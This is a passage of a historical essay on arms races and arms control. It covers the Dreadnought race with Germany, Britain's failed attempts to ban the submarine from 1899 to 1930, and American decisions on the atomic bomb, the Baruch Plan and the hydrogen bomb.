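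Ross argues that Fisher accepted Dreadnought as a stepping stone. Politicians and admirals were not ready to give up battleships, and a successful one would show sceptics that turbines and a single size of heavy gun worked. Fisher could also hurry the work at Portsmouth, a yard he had once run. He had less control over the Invincible, which a private firm, Armstrong Whitworth, had designed and was building. Portsmouth finished Dreadnought in about 14 months instead of the usual two years, partly by using guns and turrets meant for other ships, including the two Lord Nelsons, which fell so far behind that they did not enter service until 1908.

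The rush worked against Fisher because the first battlecruiser was not ready for trials until the autumn of 1908. For about two years, Dreadnought was the only one of the two designs the navy had tested at sea. In January 1906 a committee packed with Fisher's supporters recommended that the next armoured ships all be dreadnoughts. Japan had just defeated Russia, which reduced the need for fast cruisers in distant oceans, and the remaining threat came from Germany, which was building battleships.

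Ross admits that some of this is conjecture, and Fisher made a point of never explaining himself. Nicholas Lambert's version has met stronger resistance. The navy's 1907 war plans gave the main role to large armoured ships. Lambert called the plans a smokescreen, partly because they left out the strategy he attributes to Fisher. Seligmann objects in *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory* that this reasoning is circular. George Ballard, the officer who oversaw the plans, described them as realistic and officially approved, and Fisher stationed his newest battleships at the Nore, facing the North Sea.

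Some revisionists also say that the Admiralty destroyed the papers that would prove their case. About 98 per cent of its files are gone, but its old registers still list them, so Seligmann thinks anyone who makes this claim should be able to name the missing files.

Christopher Bell disputed Nicholas Lambert's account of what followed under Winston Churchill, who ran the Admiralty from 1911. They debated it in the journal *War in History* in 2012 and 2013, according to an abstract by Capet. In *A Revolution in Naval Affairs*, Morgan-Owen argues that continuity explains many aspects of Admiralty policy better than revolution does.

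Fisher's enthusiasm for battlecruisers is well documented, and the orders of 1905 are hard to understand without it. The evidence that he secretly meant to defend Britain without battleships is much weaker, and his enthusiasm for battlecruisers does not prove it.

### The case for waiting

Before Fisher, the Royal Navy had made a rule of its practice in the ironclad years, which was to wait for rivals to innovate and then outbuild them. Ross (2010), in *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution*, describes this as deliberate conservatism in design, in which the yards built batches of similar ships until a foreign improvement was worth copying.

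John Brooks argued in 2007 that Britain should have built another improved version of the older type of battleship, which he thinks would have left it just as safe and delayed the next round of the race. Early in 1905 Britain's position was strong and improving. Only the Americans were working towards an all-big-gun battleship, and theirs was small and progressing rather slowly. Germany would not consider more than four 11-inch guns per ship until it had news of Dreadnought.

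Ross replies that Brooks hardly mentions the battlecruiser. Once Britain had ordered the Invincibles, which were faster than a Lord Nelson and had twice as many 12-inch guns, more Lord Nelsons made little sense. The yards also needed regular orders to keep their plant and workers, so the navy could not pause battleship building for a few years. These are good reasons not to order more Lord Nelsons, but they do not show that Britain had to introduce the new generation in 1905, because the Invincibles were Fisher's choice too.

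By the threshold rule for going first, Brooks has the better case on Germany. Germany was unlikely to move first, and Britain could have recovered quickly if it had, because it built faster than anybody else. Being a year or two behind the Americans would have carried little danger. Britain could not have waited long, though, because an American dreadnought would have been at sea by 1910 or so, and Germany would probably have copied that instead. Waiting would have given Britain a few more years' use of its older fleet while its lead in building speed was shrinking, as Admiralty intelligence soon began to suggest.

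Fisher may also have hoped to frighten rivals out of competing. Ross thinks he wanted the speed of Dreadnought's construction to make them hesitate over their own programmes, but it did not have that effect on Germany.

### Protests at home

White attacked the policy in the magazine The Nineteenth Century in April 1906. He argued that the navy could never repeat the 14-month building time, because achieving it had meant taking parts intended for other ships and disrupting work elsewhere. He also thought the secrecy kept only the public ignorant, since foreign experts could see most of what they needed. He returned to the subject in June 1908 with *The Cult of the Monster Warship*. By February 1909 he was calling the decision to force the pace in 1905 a grave mistake and denying that the new ship had made all older battleships obsolete.

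White had designed many of those older battleships, so he had a personal stake in their value, and Fisher counted him among a "syndicate of discontent". But his point about the older ships was sound. They could still fight other pre-dreadnoughts, which were most of the battleships Britain's rivals had in 1909.

David Lloyd George, the finance minister, complained more broadly at a peace meeting in July 1908 that Britain had started building dreadnoughts when it already had overwhelming strength at sea. *Universal Peace* (1908), a cabled report in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, quotes him as saying, "We did not require them, nobody else was building them". The second claim was right about Germany but wrong about Japan, which had already begun the Satsuma. Lloyd George added that Germany had its own reasons to feel insecure, since it had no two-power standard for its army.

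### Tirpitz's opportunity

Tirpitz at first saw Fisher's *Dreadnought* as a "golden opportunity" to reach parity with Britain, because both navies would start again from "point zero", according to Michael Epkenhans's account, as reported in Ferreiro's review of *The Dreadnought and the Edwardian Age*. Both navies did start from close to zero in the new ships, but Britain kept its lead in shipyards, gun factories and tax revenue.

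The table shows how many dreadnoughts and battlecruisers each government ordered, by naval programme year. It leaves out three ships that Australia, New Zealand and the Malay States paid for. The British financial year ran from April to March, so the last row reaches into 1914. *Dreadnought* (Kelley Ross, 2004) lists the early ships by name.

| Programme | British orders | German orders | British total | German total |
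|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 1907 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| 1909 | 8 | 4 | 20 | 13 |
| 1910 | 5 | 4 | 25 | 17 |
| 1911 | 5 | 4 | 30 | 21 |
| 1912 | 4 | 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 1913 | 5 | 3 | 39 | 26 |

For three years Tirpitz's hope looked reasonable. Britain ordered four ships of the new type before Germany ordered any, but then ordered fewer than the two-power standard seemed to require. In 1906 the government dropped a battleship from the programme because relations with France had improved and Russia was weak, and in 1908 it ordered only two ships to Germany's four. By then Britain had ordered 12 to Germany's 9, a lead of only a third, although it had far outnumbered Germany in older battleships.

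### The scare of 1909

Late in 1908 the Admiralty received reports that Germany had secretly ordered battleships ahead of its published timetable, and that builders were already collecting materials for ships they were not due to start until April 1909. British planners had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers by spring 1912, but now thought it might have 17 or even 21, while Britain would have 18.

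The reports alarmed the Admiralty because it had already begun to doubt that Britain could outbuild Germany, according to Seligmann. In 1906 Commander Philip Dumas, the British naval attaché in Berlin, toured the German yards. He concluded that six of them could each finish an 18,000-ton battleship within two years if the government put speed first. The main constraint was heavy guns and their mountings, which took longer to make than the ship that carried them. Germany bought most of these from Krupp, whose works in Essen grew by an average of 5.2 acres a year between 1903 and 1908.

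Some of the information came from H. H. Mulliner, who managed a British arms company and stood to profit from new orders. The Admiralty knew this, and a senior officer asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". Dumas himself visited Krupp and saw new construction everywhere.

When the fears became public, campaigners demanded eight new ships in one year under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". Lloyd George and Churchill led the opposition in the cabinet. In April 1909 Lloyd George told Parliament that Britain could not afford "to build navies against nightmares", and that wasting £8,000,000 on imaginary fleets would be criminal insanity. In the same speech he promised to raise enough money for all eight ships in case they proved necessary (Hansard, 1909), and Britain ordered them all.

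The German acceleration never came. Lloyd George dismissed the reports as contractors' gossip, and several historians have treated the scare as invented or exaggerated. Seligmann argues that it had some basis, since the Admiralty had spent years collecting evidence of what German yards and Krupp could do. The Admiralty wrongly expected Germany to speed up, though it was right that Germany could now build much faster than before.

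The eight ships put Britain well ahead again. The increase in naval spending helped produce Lloyd George's "people's budget" of 1909, which set off a long political fight over taxes. But Britain could raise the money. Martin Daunton, another contributor to the volume that Ferreiro reviewed, argues that a more progressive income tax let the government pay for both old-age pensions and dreadnoughts. Germany also had to pay for a large army, and it cut naval budgets as war with France and Russia became more likely. Tirpitz came to regret his decision as Britain outspent and outbuilt Germany.

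When war began in August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service and Germany had 17. Fisher's ship therefore did not end Britain's command of the sea. But Britain had paid for most of this margin after 1908, and it was narrower than the margin in older ships. Brooks's argument is hard to settle because nobody can say how much the race would have cost if the Americans had started it.

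### Copying a battleship, then and now

Gilli and Gilli calculate that Germany matched Dreadnought within three to five years, although it had started with little more than a decade of experience in building modern warships. Tirpitz had discouraged German research on turbines, and when he realised his mistake he got a British company to set up a turbine plant in Germany. By 1910–11 even German firms without foreign partners were making modern turbines, some of them better than British ones.

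Range-finding equipment followed the same pattern. The German navy had planned to fight at about 6,000 yards, so it neglected instruments for longer distances. After Dreadnought appeared, it began work on a better device and bought a British one to test against it. The two performed about equally well. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British heavy shells and 2.3 per cent of German ones hit their targets. Such similar rates do not suggest a large technical gap, though hit rates also depend on light, range and training.

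Germany could catch up quickly because warships of that time drew on skills its civilian industry already had, such as Krupp's steelmaking and chemical companies' knowledge of how to make propellants. Engineers could also learn much of what they needed from drawings or by examining a finished machine.

Gilli and Gilli think that copying a rival's weapons has become much harder. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and a small error in any of them can ruin the aircraft. Much of the necessary knowledge now lies in the experience of large teams, who cannot write all of it down. Even the original maker can lose it. When the United States needed more Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, to refurbish them, it had few records of the process and almost none of the old staff. Recreating the material took ten years and more than $90 million.

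A leader has more reason to introduce a new technology first when copying is slow, because it keeps its head start for longer if it goes first and takes longer to catch up if a rival does. Fisher's navy had less reason to go first with Dreadnought, because Germany could copy the ship in a few years and Britain could have copied a German one at least as fast.

The evidence that weapons have become harder to copy comes mainly from one comparison, between German battleships and Chinese stealth fighters. China had far more access to foreign technology than Germany did, partly through espionage, yet Gilli and Gilli judged its stealth fighter still inferior to the American F-22 twenty years after the programme began. Their evidence stops in 2018. Stealth fighters are also among the most complex weapons ever built, and simpler weapons may still be easy to copy.

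## Britain's attempts to ban the submarine

Britain could respond to a French ironclad by building a better one, and to Germany's copies of Dreadnought by building more of the same type. It could not counter submarines by building its own, because submarines of the time could do little against each other. From 1899 it tried instead to persuade the other naval powers to give them up. The British navy is the leader in this case and France the main follower. The United States also refused a ban in 1921, when it was claiming a fleet equal to Britain's.

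### Fulton, Pitt and Lord St Vincent

The best-known statement of the British position came almost a century before the first British submarine. Robert Fulton, an American inventor, offered France a submarine called the Nautilus, then moved to Britain in 1804, while the two countries were at war. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Catamaran Expeditions* (1944), he asked £10,000 for coming to Britain and £100,000 for his invention.

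In Britain, Fulton worked on a simpler weapon, copper cases of gunpowder with clockwork timers, which he called torpedoes. On 15 October 1805, near the home of the prime minister, William Pitt, he tested them on a brig, the Dorothea, in front of naval officers. Twenty minutes before the explosion, one captain said he would not mind eating dinner above a torpedo. Two rowing boats dropped a pair of torpedoes tied together with a rope. The rope caught on the brig's anchor cable, the tide carried the torpedoes under the hull, and 180 pounds of powder broke the ship in half.

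Fulton later described the test to Earl St Vincent, a famous admiral. By Fulton's account, St Vincent called Pitt a great fool for encouraging "a mode of war which they who commanded the seas did not want", and said they would lose that command if it succeeded. The earliest source for this appears to be a footnote in Fulton's *Torpedo War, and Submarine Explosions* (1810), which he wrote to persuade President Madison and Congress to adopt his torpedoes. He therefore had good reason to report that they frightened a British admiral.

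The remark also concerned drifting explosives rather than submarines, but Admiral Sir Edmund Fremantle presented it as the navy's natural attitude to submarines in his introduction to Fyfe (1902), *Submarine Warfare Past, Present, and Future*. He also wrote that St Vincent was First Lord of the Admiralty at the time, but St Vincent had left that post in 1804, before the Dorothea test.

St Vincent may well have said something like this, but it was not government policy. Pitt faced the threat of a French invasion and was willing to try Fulton's weapons. The weapons never destroyed an enemy ship in war, so Britain did not need to settle the question for decades.

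### Why submarines worried the largest navy

Fremantle recalled that around 1870 the self-propelled Whitehead torpedo travelled at about 7 knots for 1,000 yards. By about 1900 it could travel at 30 knots for 2,000 yards and carry three times the explosive. A submarine could bring such a torpedo close to a battleship without being seen. In 1901 a member of Parliament said a submarine cost £25,000 and had a crew of ten. The battleship Dreadnought would cost about 67 times as much.

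Submarines threatened Britain's way of fighting France, which was to keep warships outside French ports and trap the enemy's fleet and trade inside. Fremantle thought submarines made a close blockade by large ships impossible. But he noted that they were slow and blind under water, and that a cruiser that kept moving at a distance had little to fear from them. In 1899 Captain Reginald Custance, the head of naval intelligence, wrote in a memorandum that mines and torpedoes had cancelled out what the stronger navy had gained from steam (quoted in Anderson, *"Jacky" Fisher and the 1899 Hague Conference*).

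The greater danger was to merchant ships, but it drew less attention. Under the law of war, a warship was supposed to stop a merchant ship and get its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine with a crew of eight had no men to spare to put aboard a captured ship and no room for prisoners. If it surfaced to give a warning, even a small gun might sink it. Submarines could therefore attack trade effectively only by breaking the rules, and Britain was vulnerable to such attacks because it depended on imported food.

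Fremantle also saw that a submarine fleet of any size gave little protection against a few well-handled enemy submarines. This changes the choice described by the threshold rule, because Britain could neither prevent the damage by building submarines first nor repair it by building them quickly after a rival did. It could still try to make rivals less likely to build submarines at all, and a treaty was the obvious way to do that.

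### The Hague, 1899

Tsar Nicholas II of Russia gave Britain an opportunity when he invited governments to a peace conference at The Hague whose agenda included a submarine ban. In nine pages, Custance attacked nearly every other Russian proposal but supported this one. "The submarine boat is the arm of the weaker navy," he wrote, and a ban would make British blockades more effective. George Goschen, the First Lord, expected the conference to collapse, with each power trying to blame the others.

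Fisher, Britain's naval delegate, argued for a ban if every nation accepted it. According to *The Two Hague Conferences*, Germany, Russia, Japan, Italy and Denmark took the same position. France replied that the submarine was a defensive weapon. Austria-Hungary wanted it to protect harbours, while the Netherlands, Siam, and Sweden and Norway called it the rightful weapon of the small and feeble. Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval historian and delegate, wanted his government to remain free to use submarines. Ten states voted for the ban and nine, including the United States, voted against, so the conference did not adopt it.

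Britain risked little by supporting a ban conditionally, since a single refusal would release it and France, which already had submarines, was unlikely to agree. Britain was also plainly acting in its own interest. At the same conference, the Admiralty blocked any discussion of undersea telegraph cables in wartime, because without rules the power that commanded the sea would control them.

The two sides split similarly over mines at the second Hague conference in 1907. Britain wanted strict limits, and two German delegates complained that even the milder rules proposed would cripple small fleets. Britain also had a strong humanitarian case, since China reported that mines left over from the Russo-Japanese War had killed 500 to 600 of its citizens.

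### Dismissing submarines while buying them

In April 1900 Goschen told Parliament that submarines seemed, for the immediate future, "essentially a weapon for maritime Powers on the defensive". He thought Britain should look for ways to beat them instead of building its own (Hansard, 1900). In May he said the Admiralty had made no experiments but was watching foreign ones closely.

That summer the American company that built John Holland's submarines offered to supply some to Britain. By November, according to the ship reference site Navypedia, the Admiralty had an outline agreement for five boats and had asked the Treasury for secret funds. On 14 December a member of Parliament asked whether the Admiralty had made any experiments or would do so. The Admiralty's spokesman replied, "I cannot say", according to Hansard. The government announced the purchase in March 1901.

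Popular accounts exaggerate the Admiralty's contempt. Fyfe's scornful speech for "the official mind" reads like a quotation but is his own parody. *Holland Class*, a page on a British submarine history site, repeats the phrase "damned un-English weapon" without naming a speaker. Goschen's own words were more careful, and he may have believed them in April, before the American offer, but by December the Admiralty was plainly hiding something.

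The Admiralty said it wanted to find out what submarines could do. H. O. Arnold-Forster, who spoke for it in the Commons, said in 1901 that he hoped such inventions would never prosper, but that Britain, beside the narrow Channel, could not risk being unprepared. The Holland boats were about 63 feet long and had one torpedo tube. Their submerged range was less than 30 nautical miles, since they could run under water at 7 knots for only four hours. Even so, by February 1902 the Admiralty had decided to keep adding submarines, according to Hansard, and the next year it asked for ten.

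Fisher went further in January 1904, less than five years after arguing for a ban, when he wrote to Arthur Balfour, the prime minister, that soon no fleet would be able to stay in the English Channel or the Mediterranean. He added that submarines at Malta, Gibraltar and other British bases would "make us more powerful than ever". In the scheme Ross describes, submarines guarding home waters would also free Fisher's battlecruisers to go overseas.

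Although the submarine was the weaker navy's weapon, it could help Britain defend against invasion, because an invader had to cross narrow water in slow transports. But submarines in the Channel could not protect grain ships in the Atlantic. In April 1917, after Germany had ordered its submarines to sink ships without warning, they and other German weapons sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping. Britain survived partly by grouping merchant ships into escorted convoys.

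### Washington, 1921–22

In the peace treaty of 1919, the victors banned Germany from having submarines, but they found it harder to persuade each other to give them up. In late 1921 the United States invited the main naval powers to Washington, where Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, proposed limiting the battleship fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. His plan gave Britain and the United States 90,000 tons of submarines each and Japan 54,000.

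Lord Lee, then First Lord, pointed out that these limits exceeded what the three navies already had. He called submarines a weapon of murder and piracy, useful mainly against merchant ships. On 22 December he offered to scrap Britain's whole submarine fleet, about 80,000 tons, if the others scrapped theirs. Douglas quotes him in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921* calling the fleet the largest and probably the most efficient in the world. Britain now led in submarines too, but it would have been safer if no country had them.

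The other four delegations refused. Albert Sarraut of France said that submarines helped countries without many battleships stay independent, and that Germany's conduct justified condemning Germany but not the submarine. Italy's delegation added that five naval powers could not decide a question that concerned many other countries. Japan's delegate said any weapon could become illegitimate if nobody restricted its use, and asked for better rules.

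Hughes then suggested lower limits. The table shows his offer and the replies, as Douglas reports them.

| Country | Hughes's second offer (tons) | Reply | Main reason for keeping submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 60,000 | Accepted, but preferred none | None: it wanted abolition |
| United States | 60,000 | Its own proposal | Scouting and defending Pacific islands |
| Japan | 31,452 | At least 54,000 | Cheap and effective defence for an island nation |
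| France | 31,391 | At least 90,000 | Protecting its coasts, colonies and sea routes |
| Italy | 21,000 | Only with equality to France | Protecting its sea routes |

Balfour, now leading the British delegation, said that France could want 90,000 tons of submarines only to destroy trade, and asked whom it was building them against. Lee produced an article by a French officer, Captain Castex, which he said defended Germany's submarine campaign. Admiral de Bon called the article a "monstrosity" and disowned it. The Spectator (1922) reported Sarraut's complaint that the others had fixed France's tonnage "without taking any account of her manifest needs".

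In a secret dispatch, Winston Churchill told Balfour that a ban on submarines was unlikely, and that if the attempt failed Britain must keep complete freedom to build cruisers and anti-submarine ships. The conference limited battleships and aircraft carriers but set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines.

American officials were franker in private. Captain Bemis of the navy's submarine section thought Britain naturally wanted to outlaw a weapon that challenged its supremacy. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, wrote that submarines would be most valuable against "the two island empires", Britain and Japan. Another officer thought submarines might keep Britain from going to war at all. The United States had supported abolishing submarines at the Paris peace conference, but now its planners were thinking about a war with Japan.

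### Rules instead of a ban

The conference did agree on rules drafted by the American delegate Elihu Root. Submarines would have to obey the same law as surface ships when they stopped merchant vessels, and could not be used as commerce destroyers. Anyone who broke the rules could be punished as a pirate. France did not ratify the treaty, so it never took effect. Two American admirals had doubted it from the start. William Pratt compared it to Prohibition, and William Sims predicted that any country facing defeat would use submarines to save itself, regardless of public opinion.

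British officials believed they could get the submarine abolished by raising the matter repeatedly. In 1925 Lee suggested that President Coolidge call a conference on abolition, an idea that The Harvard Crimson's *Dodging the Issue* (1925) dismissed as political colour-blindness. Britain tried again at the London naval conference of 1930, with American support, but France and Japan refused. Britain, the United States and Japan each accepted a limit of 52,700 tons of submarines, which gave Japan equality in submarines even though it had agreed to fewer battleships than the other two.

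The London treaty also contained a narrower rule than Root's. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety. Lifeboats counted only if, in the weather at the time, land or another ship was near enough to make them safe. Ships that persistently refused to stop, or resisted a search, lost this protection. A protocol of 1936 opened the rule to all states, and Germany accepted it that year. Britain had already dropped its insistence that Germany have no submarines when the two countries signed a naval agreement in 1935.

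On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner Athenia without warning. Germany removed its remaining restrictions on submarine attacks over the following months. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which let Germany argue that they were no longer civilian vessels. In May 1940 Britain ordered its submarines to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and its submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

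At Nuremberg in 1946 the judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had broken the protocol. Because of the British order and the American campaign, they did not base his sentence on those breaches.

### Why the other powers would not agree

Douglas concludes that states are unlikely to limit a weapon that serves their interests. This is too broad, since the Washington Conference also limited battleships, which all five navies valued. Battleships were very expensive, so each power saved money by agreeing, and the ratios left Britain and the United States with the largest fleets. Submarines were cheap, so a ban would have saved the smaller navies too little to make up for what they would lose.

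Britain would also have given up less than Lee's offer suggested. At sea, France worried mainly about Britain's surface fleet, and abolishing submarines would have left that fleet in place and made it safer. Captain Frank Schofield, an American officer who had proposed abolition before the conference, argued that it would hardly change the relative strength of the world's navies. That was true if strength was measured in battleships, but the French wanted submarines because they could not match Britain in battleships.

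The agreement on battleships made this problem worse. France had reluctantly accepted a ratio of 1.67 to Britain's 5, and Sarraut cited that sacrifice as a reason to keep submarines. Britain might have won him over by offering France more battleships, but that would have reduced the lead Britain was trying to protect. Later agreements that did limit a weapon, such as those on nuclear arms, gave the states without it something in return.

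## The United States and nuclear weapons

A state with a few nuclear weapons can deter an enemy that has many more factories, ships and soldiers, much as submarines helped weak navies against strong ones. The United States built the first atomic bomb and later the first hydrogen bomb, although it had more factories than any other country in the 1940s and so seems to have had good reason to prevent such weapons. In this case the United States government is the leader and the Soviet Union the main follower. From the 1960s the two also shared a lead over countries without nuclear weapons.

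### Why the strongest industrial power built the bomb

The United States began its atomic bomb project because it feared a German bomb. German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that this might make extremely powerful bombs possible. The scientists who pressed for an American project didn't know how far Germany had got. Under the threshold rule, they hardly needed to know, because it would be so bad if only Hitler had the bomb that even a small chance of it justified trying to build one first.

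Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. In 1942 its army gave up hope of having one in time for the war, and by the end of 1944 American investigators searching captured laboratories were fairly sure that none existed. The American project continued, with Japan still fighting and some officials already thinking about the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, seems to have been the only scientist to leave Los Alamos because the German threat had gone.

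After 1945 the bomb made up for the United States' lack of a large army in Europe. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, explained this to graduates at MIT after the Cold War. In Aspin (1992), *Three Propositions for a New Era Nuclear Policy*, he imagined someone offering the United States a magic wand that could make every nuclear weapon disappear, and with them all memory of how to build one. During the Cold War, he said, it would have refused the wand and asked the owner not to give it to anyone else, because without nuclear weapons the larger Soviet armies would have had the advantage.

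The United States could have afforded more soldiers, but nuclear bombs were a cheaper way to use its industry. In 1952 the NATO allies set a target of 96 divisions, counting reserves, but soon abandoned it as too expensive. Later American analysts thought that many Soviet divisions were small and poorly prepared, so the Soviet advantage in troops may have been smaller than officials believed when they made their decisions.

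### The Baruch Plan

American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to be short. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science, advised that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They thought only an international agreement could bring security. Their approach led to a March 1946 report, mostly the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and then to the American proposal that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations on 14 June.

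In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) told the delegates they were choosing "between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material, and would license and inspect the rest. The authority would punish violations, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect an offender.

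The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from the Australian foreign minister to his colleagues, quotes Baruch's order of steps. Once the control system and punishments were in operation, the manufacture of bombs would stop, the United States would dispose of existing bombs under the treaty, and the authority would have full information about how to produce atomic energy.

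Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks within three months. Detailed arrangements for control would follow.

Under the sequence of steps the United States proposed, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines, laboratories and factories to foreign inspectors while the United States still had bombs. The inspectors would also have learned where Soviet industry was, which would help anyone planning an attack. Washington would have had a large say in when the controls were good enough, and most members of the United Nations sided with it. American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb after the last one was gone, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop before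 making one.

Under the Soviet sequence of steps, the United States would have given up the atomic bomb, its counterweight to the Soviet army, in exchange for a promise it couldn't check. Because Soviet society was closed, a secret bomb project there would have been hard to find. In July Truman told Baruch that the country shouldn't throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm against it.

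Both objections were reasonable. Moving from an American monopoly to no bombs required one side to trust the other for a time, and each proposal put that risk on the rival. If the United States had given up some of its bombs as each set of controls began, the two sides might have shared the risk more evenly. Neither government seriously proposed this.

The plan offered followers more than Britain's proposed submarine ban had, since the United States would eventually have given up all its bombs and shared its knowledge. But it would have done so only as the last step. Baruch had also added the rule against vetoes. Dean Acheson, one of the officials behind the March report, thought this rule would only ensure a Soviet refusal. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll.

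Better terms would probably not have worked. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946. On 30 December the UN commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote had no effect because Gromyko could still block the plan in the Security Council.

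### The committee that opposed the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Herbert York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, notes that most American atomic scientists had predicted it would take four or five years, but nearly everyone in government was surprised. Some scientists and politicians, above all the physicist Edward Teller, now wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super".

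An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to heat and squeeze deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its atoms fuse. Deuterium is cheap, and a designer can keep adding more of it, so the explosion has no natural upper limit. Hydrogen bombs could devalue the American stock of about 170 atomic bombs, because a rival could do as much damage with just a few of them.

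The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers what to do. The General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired, met on 29 and 30 October with eight of its nine members present. Its report supported making more bomb material, developing smaller atomic bombs for battlefield use, and testing "boosting", in which a little fusion makes an atomic bomb more efficient. But none of the eight endorsed a high-priority effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super.

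The members gave an imaginative, concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They didn't exaggerate the technical problems to get their way, as critics later suggested they had. They were less sure that the weapon was worth having, and they couldn't tell whether it would destroy more area per dollar than atomic bombs.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex that said the United States should never produce such a bomb, because its use would mean slaughtering huge numbers of civilians. They doubted that an American programme would deter a Soviet one. If the Soviet Union used a Super, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its existing atomic bombs as with a Super of its own.

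Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a minority annex that called the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light", stronger language than the majority used. They wanted the United States to refuse to develop it and to invite other countries to pledge the same. They thought such a pledge could work even without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test from far away. The full committee had pointed out that only a test could show whether a design worked. A ban on testing would therefore probably have come close to a ban on the weapon, and would have been much easier to check than the Baruch Plan.

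Advocates of the hydrogen bomb expected the Soviet Union to get it sooner or later. They said that holding back would make the United States a second-class power at best and amount to surrender at worst. Truman asked Acheson, by then secretary of state, Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, and David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, for advice. According to Time's *The H-Bomb Delay*, they discussed whether the spy Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a start. Acheson and Johnson wanted to go ahead, and Lilienthal objected. Truman announced that day, 31 January 1950, that the United States would go ahead.

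Truman's government never asked the Soviet Union about a pledge. McGeorge Bundy, formerly Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books that neither government ever raised the possibility of an alternative with the other, and that they may have missed a great chance for arms control. The United States would have lost little by asking, since it could have continued its preparations while it waited.

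### Would waiting have cost much?

York explains that the device the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 used a large amount of ordinary atomic explosive to set off a small amount of fusion fuel. It was a different kind of device from the one the United States had tested nine months earlier. *Time* called it the first Russian H-bomb, which makes the Soviet Union look nine months behind. The table gives York's chronology.

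| Date | Country | Explosion | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | 10 megatons | "Mike", the first true superbomb design, with liquid fuel that made it impractical as a weapon |
| November 1952 | United States | 0.5 megatons | "King", a very large atomic bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | A few hundred kilotons | "Joe 4", partly fusion but not a superbomb |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | 15 megatons | "Bravo", with solid fuel, easily adapted for aircraft |
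| November 1955 | Soviet Union | A few megatons | The first Soviet superbomb |

The United States was therefore three years ahead with the design and about 20 months ahead with something an aircraft could carry.

York had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government set up to work on the hydrogen bomb, so his later doubts carry some weight. He imagined that Truman had followed the committee's advice in full, giving up the Super but improving atomic bombs, and that the Soviet Union had gone ahead anyway. The Soviet Joe 4 test in August 1953 would then have prompted a large American crash programme with broader support than Truman's had. The designers would have had better computers than in 1950 and data from the boosting tests. York estimated that the United States would have exploded a superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

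In York's worst plausible case, the first Soviet superbomb would still have come in 1955, about when it actually did. He thought 1957 or 1958 much more likely, because Soviet scientists would not have learned from Mike that a better design existed. In either case, the Soviet Union would have needed several years to turn a prototype into a large number of weapons, and the United States had more capacity to build them. Meanwhile, the United States would have had bombs like King, which was at least as powerful as Joe 4.

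York's argument applies the old British case for waiting and outbuilding to bombs. The Soviet Union was almost certain to move, since York says both countries started high-priority programmes at about the same time. When a rival is sure to move, the threshold rule depends only on whether the leader does better by going first than second, and York thought the difference was small. Waiting also kept open a chance that both sides would agree not to build the weapon. He put that chance at much less than even, but thought an agreement would be valuable enough to justify a small risk.

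The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design both Soviet devices in the table, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and exploited it. His account weakens the hope of an agreement while Stalin was alive, though Stalin died in March 1953. It does much less to weaken York's claim that the United States could have caught up.

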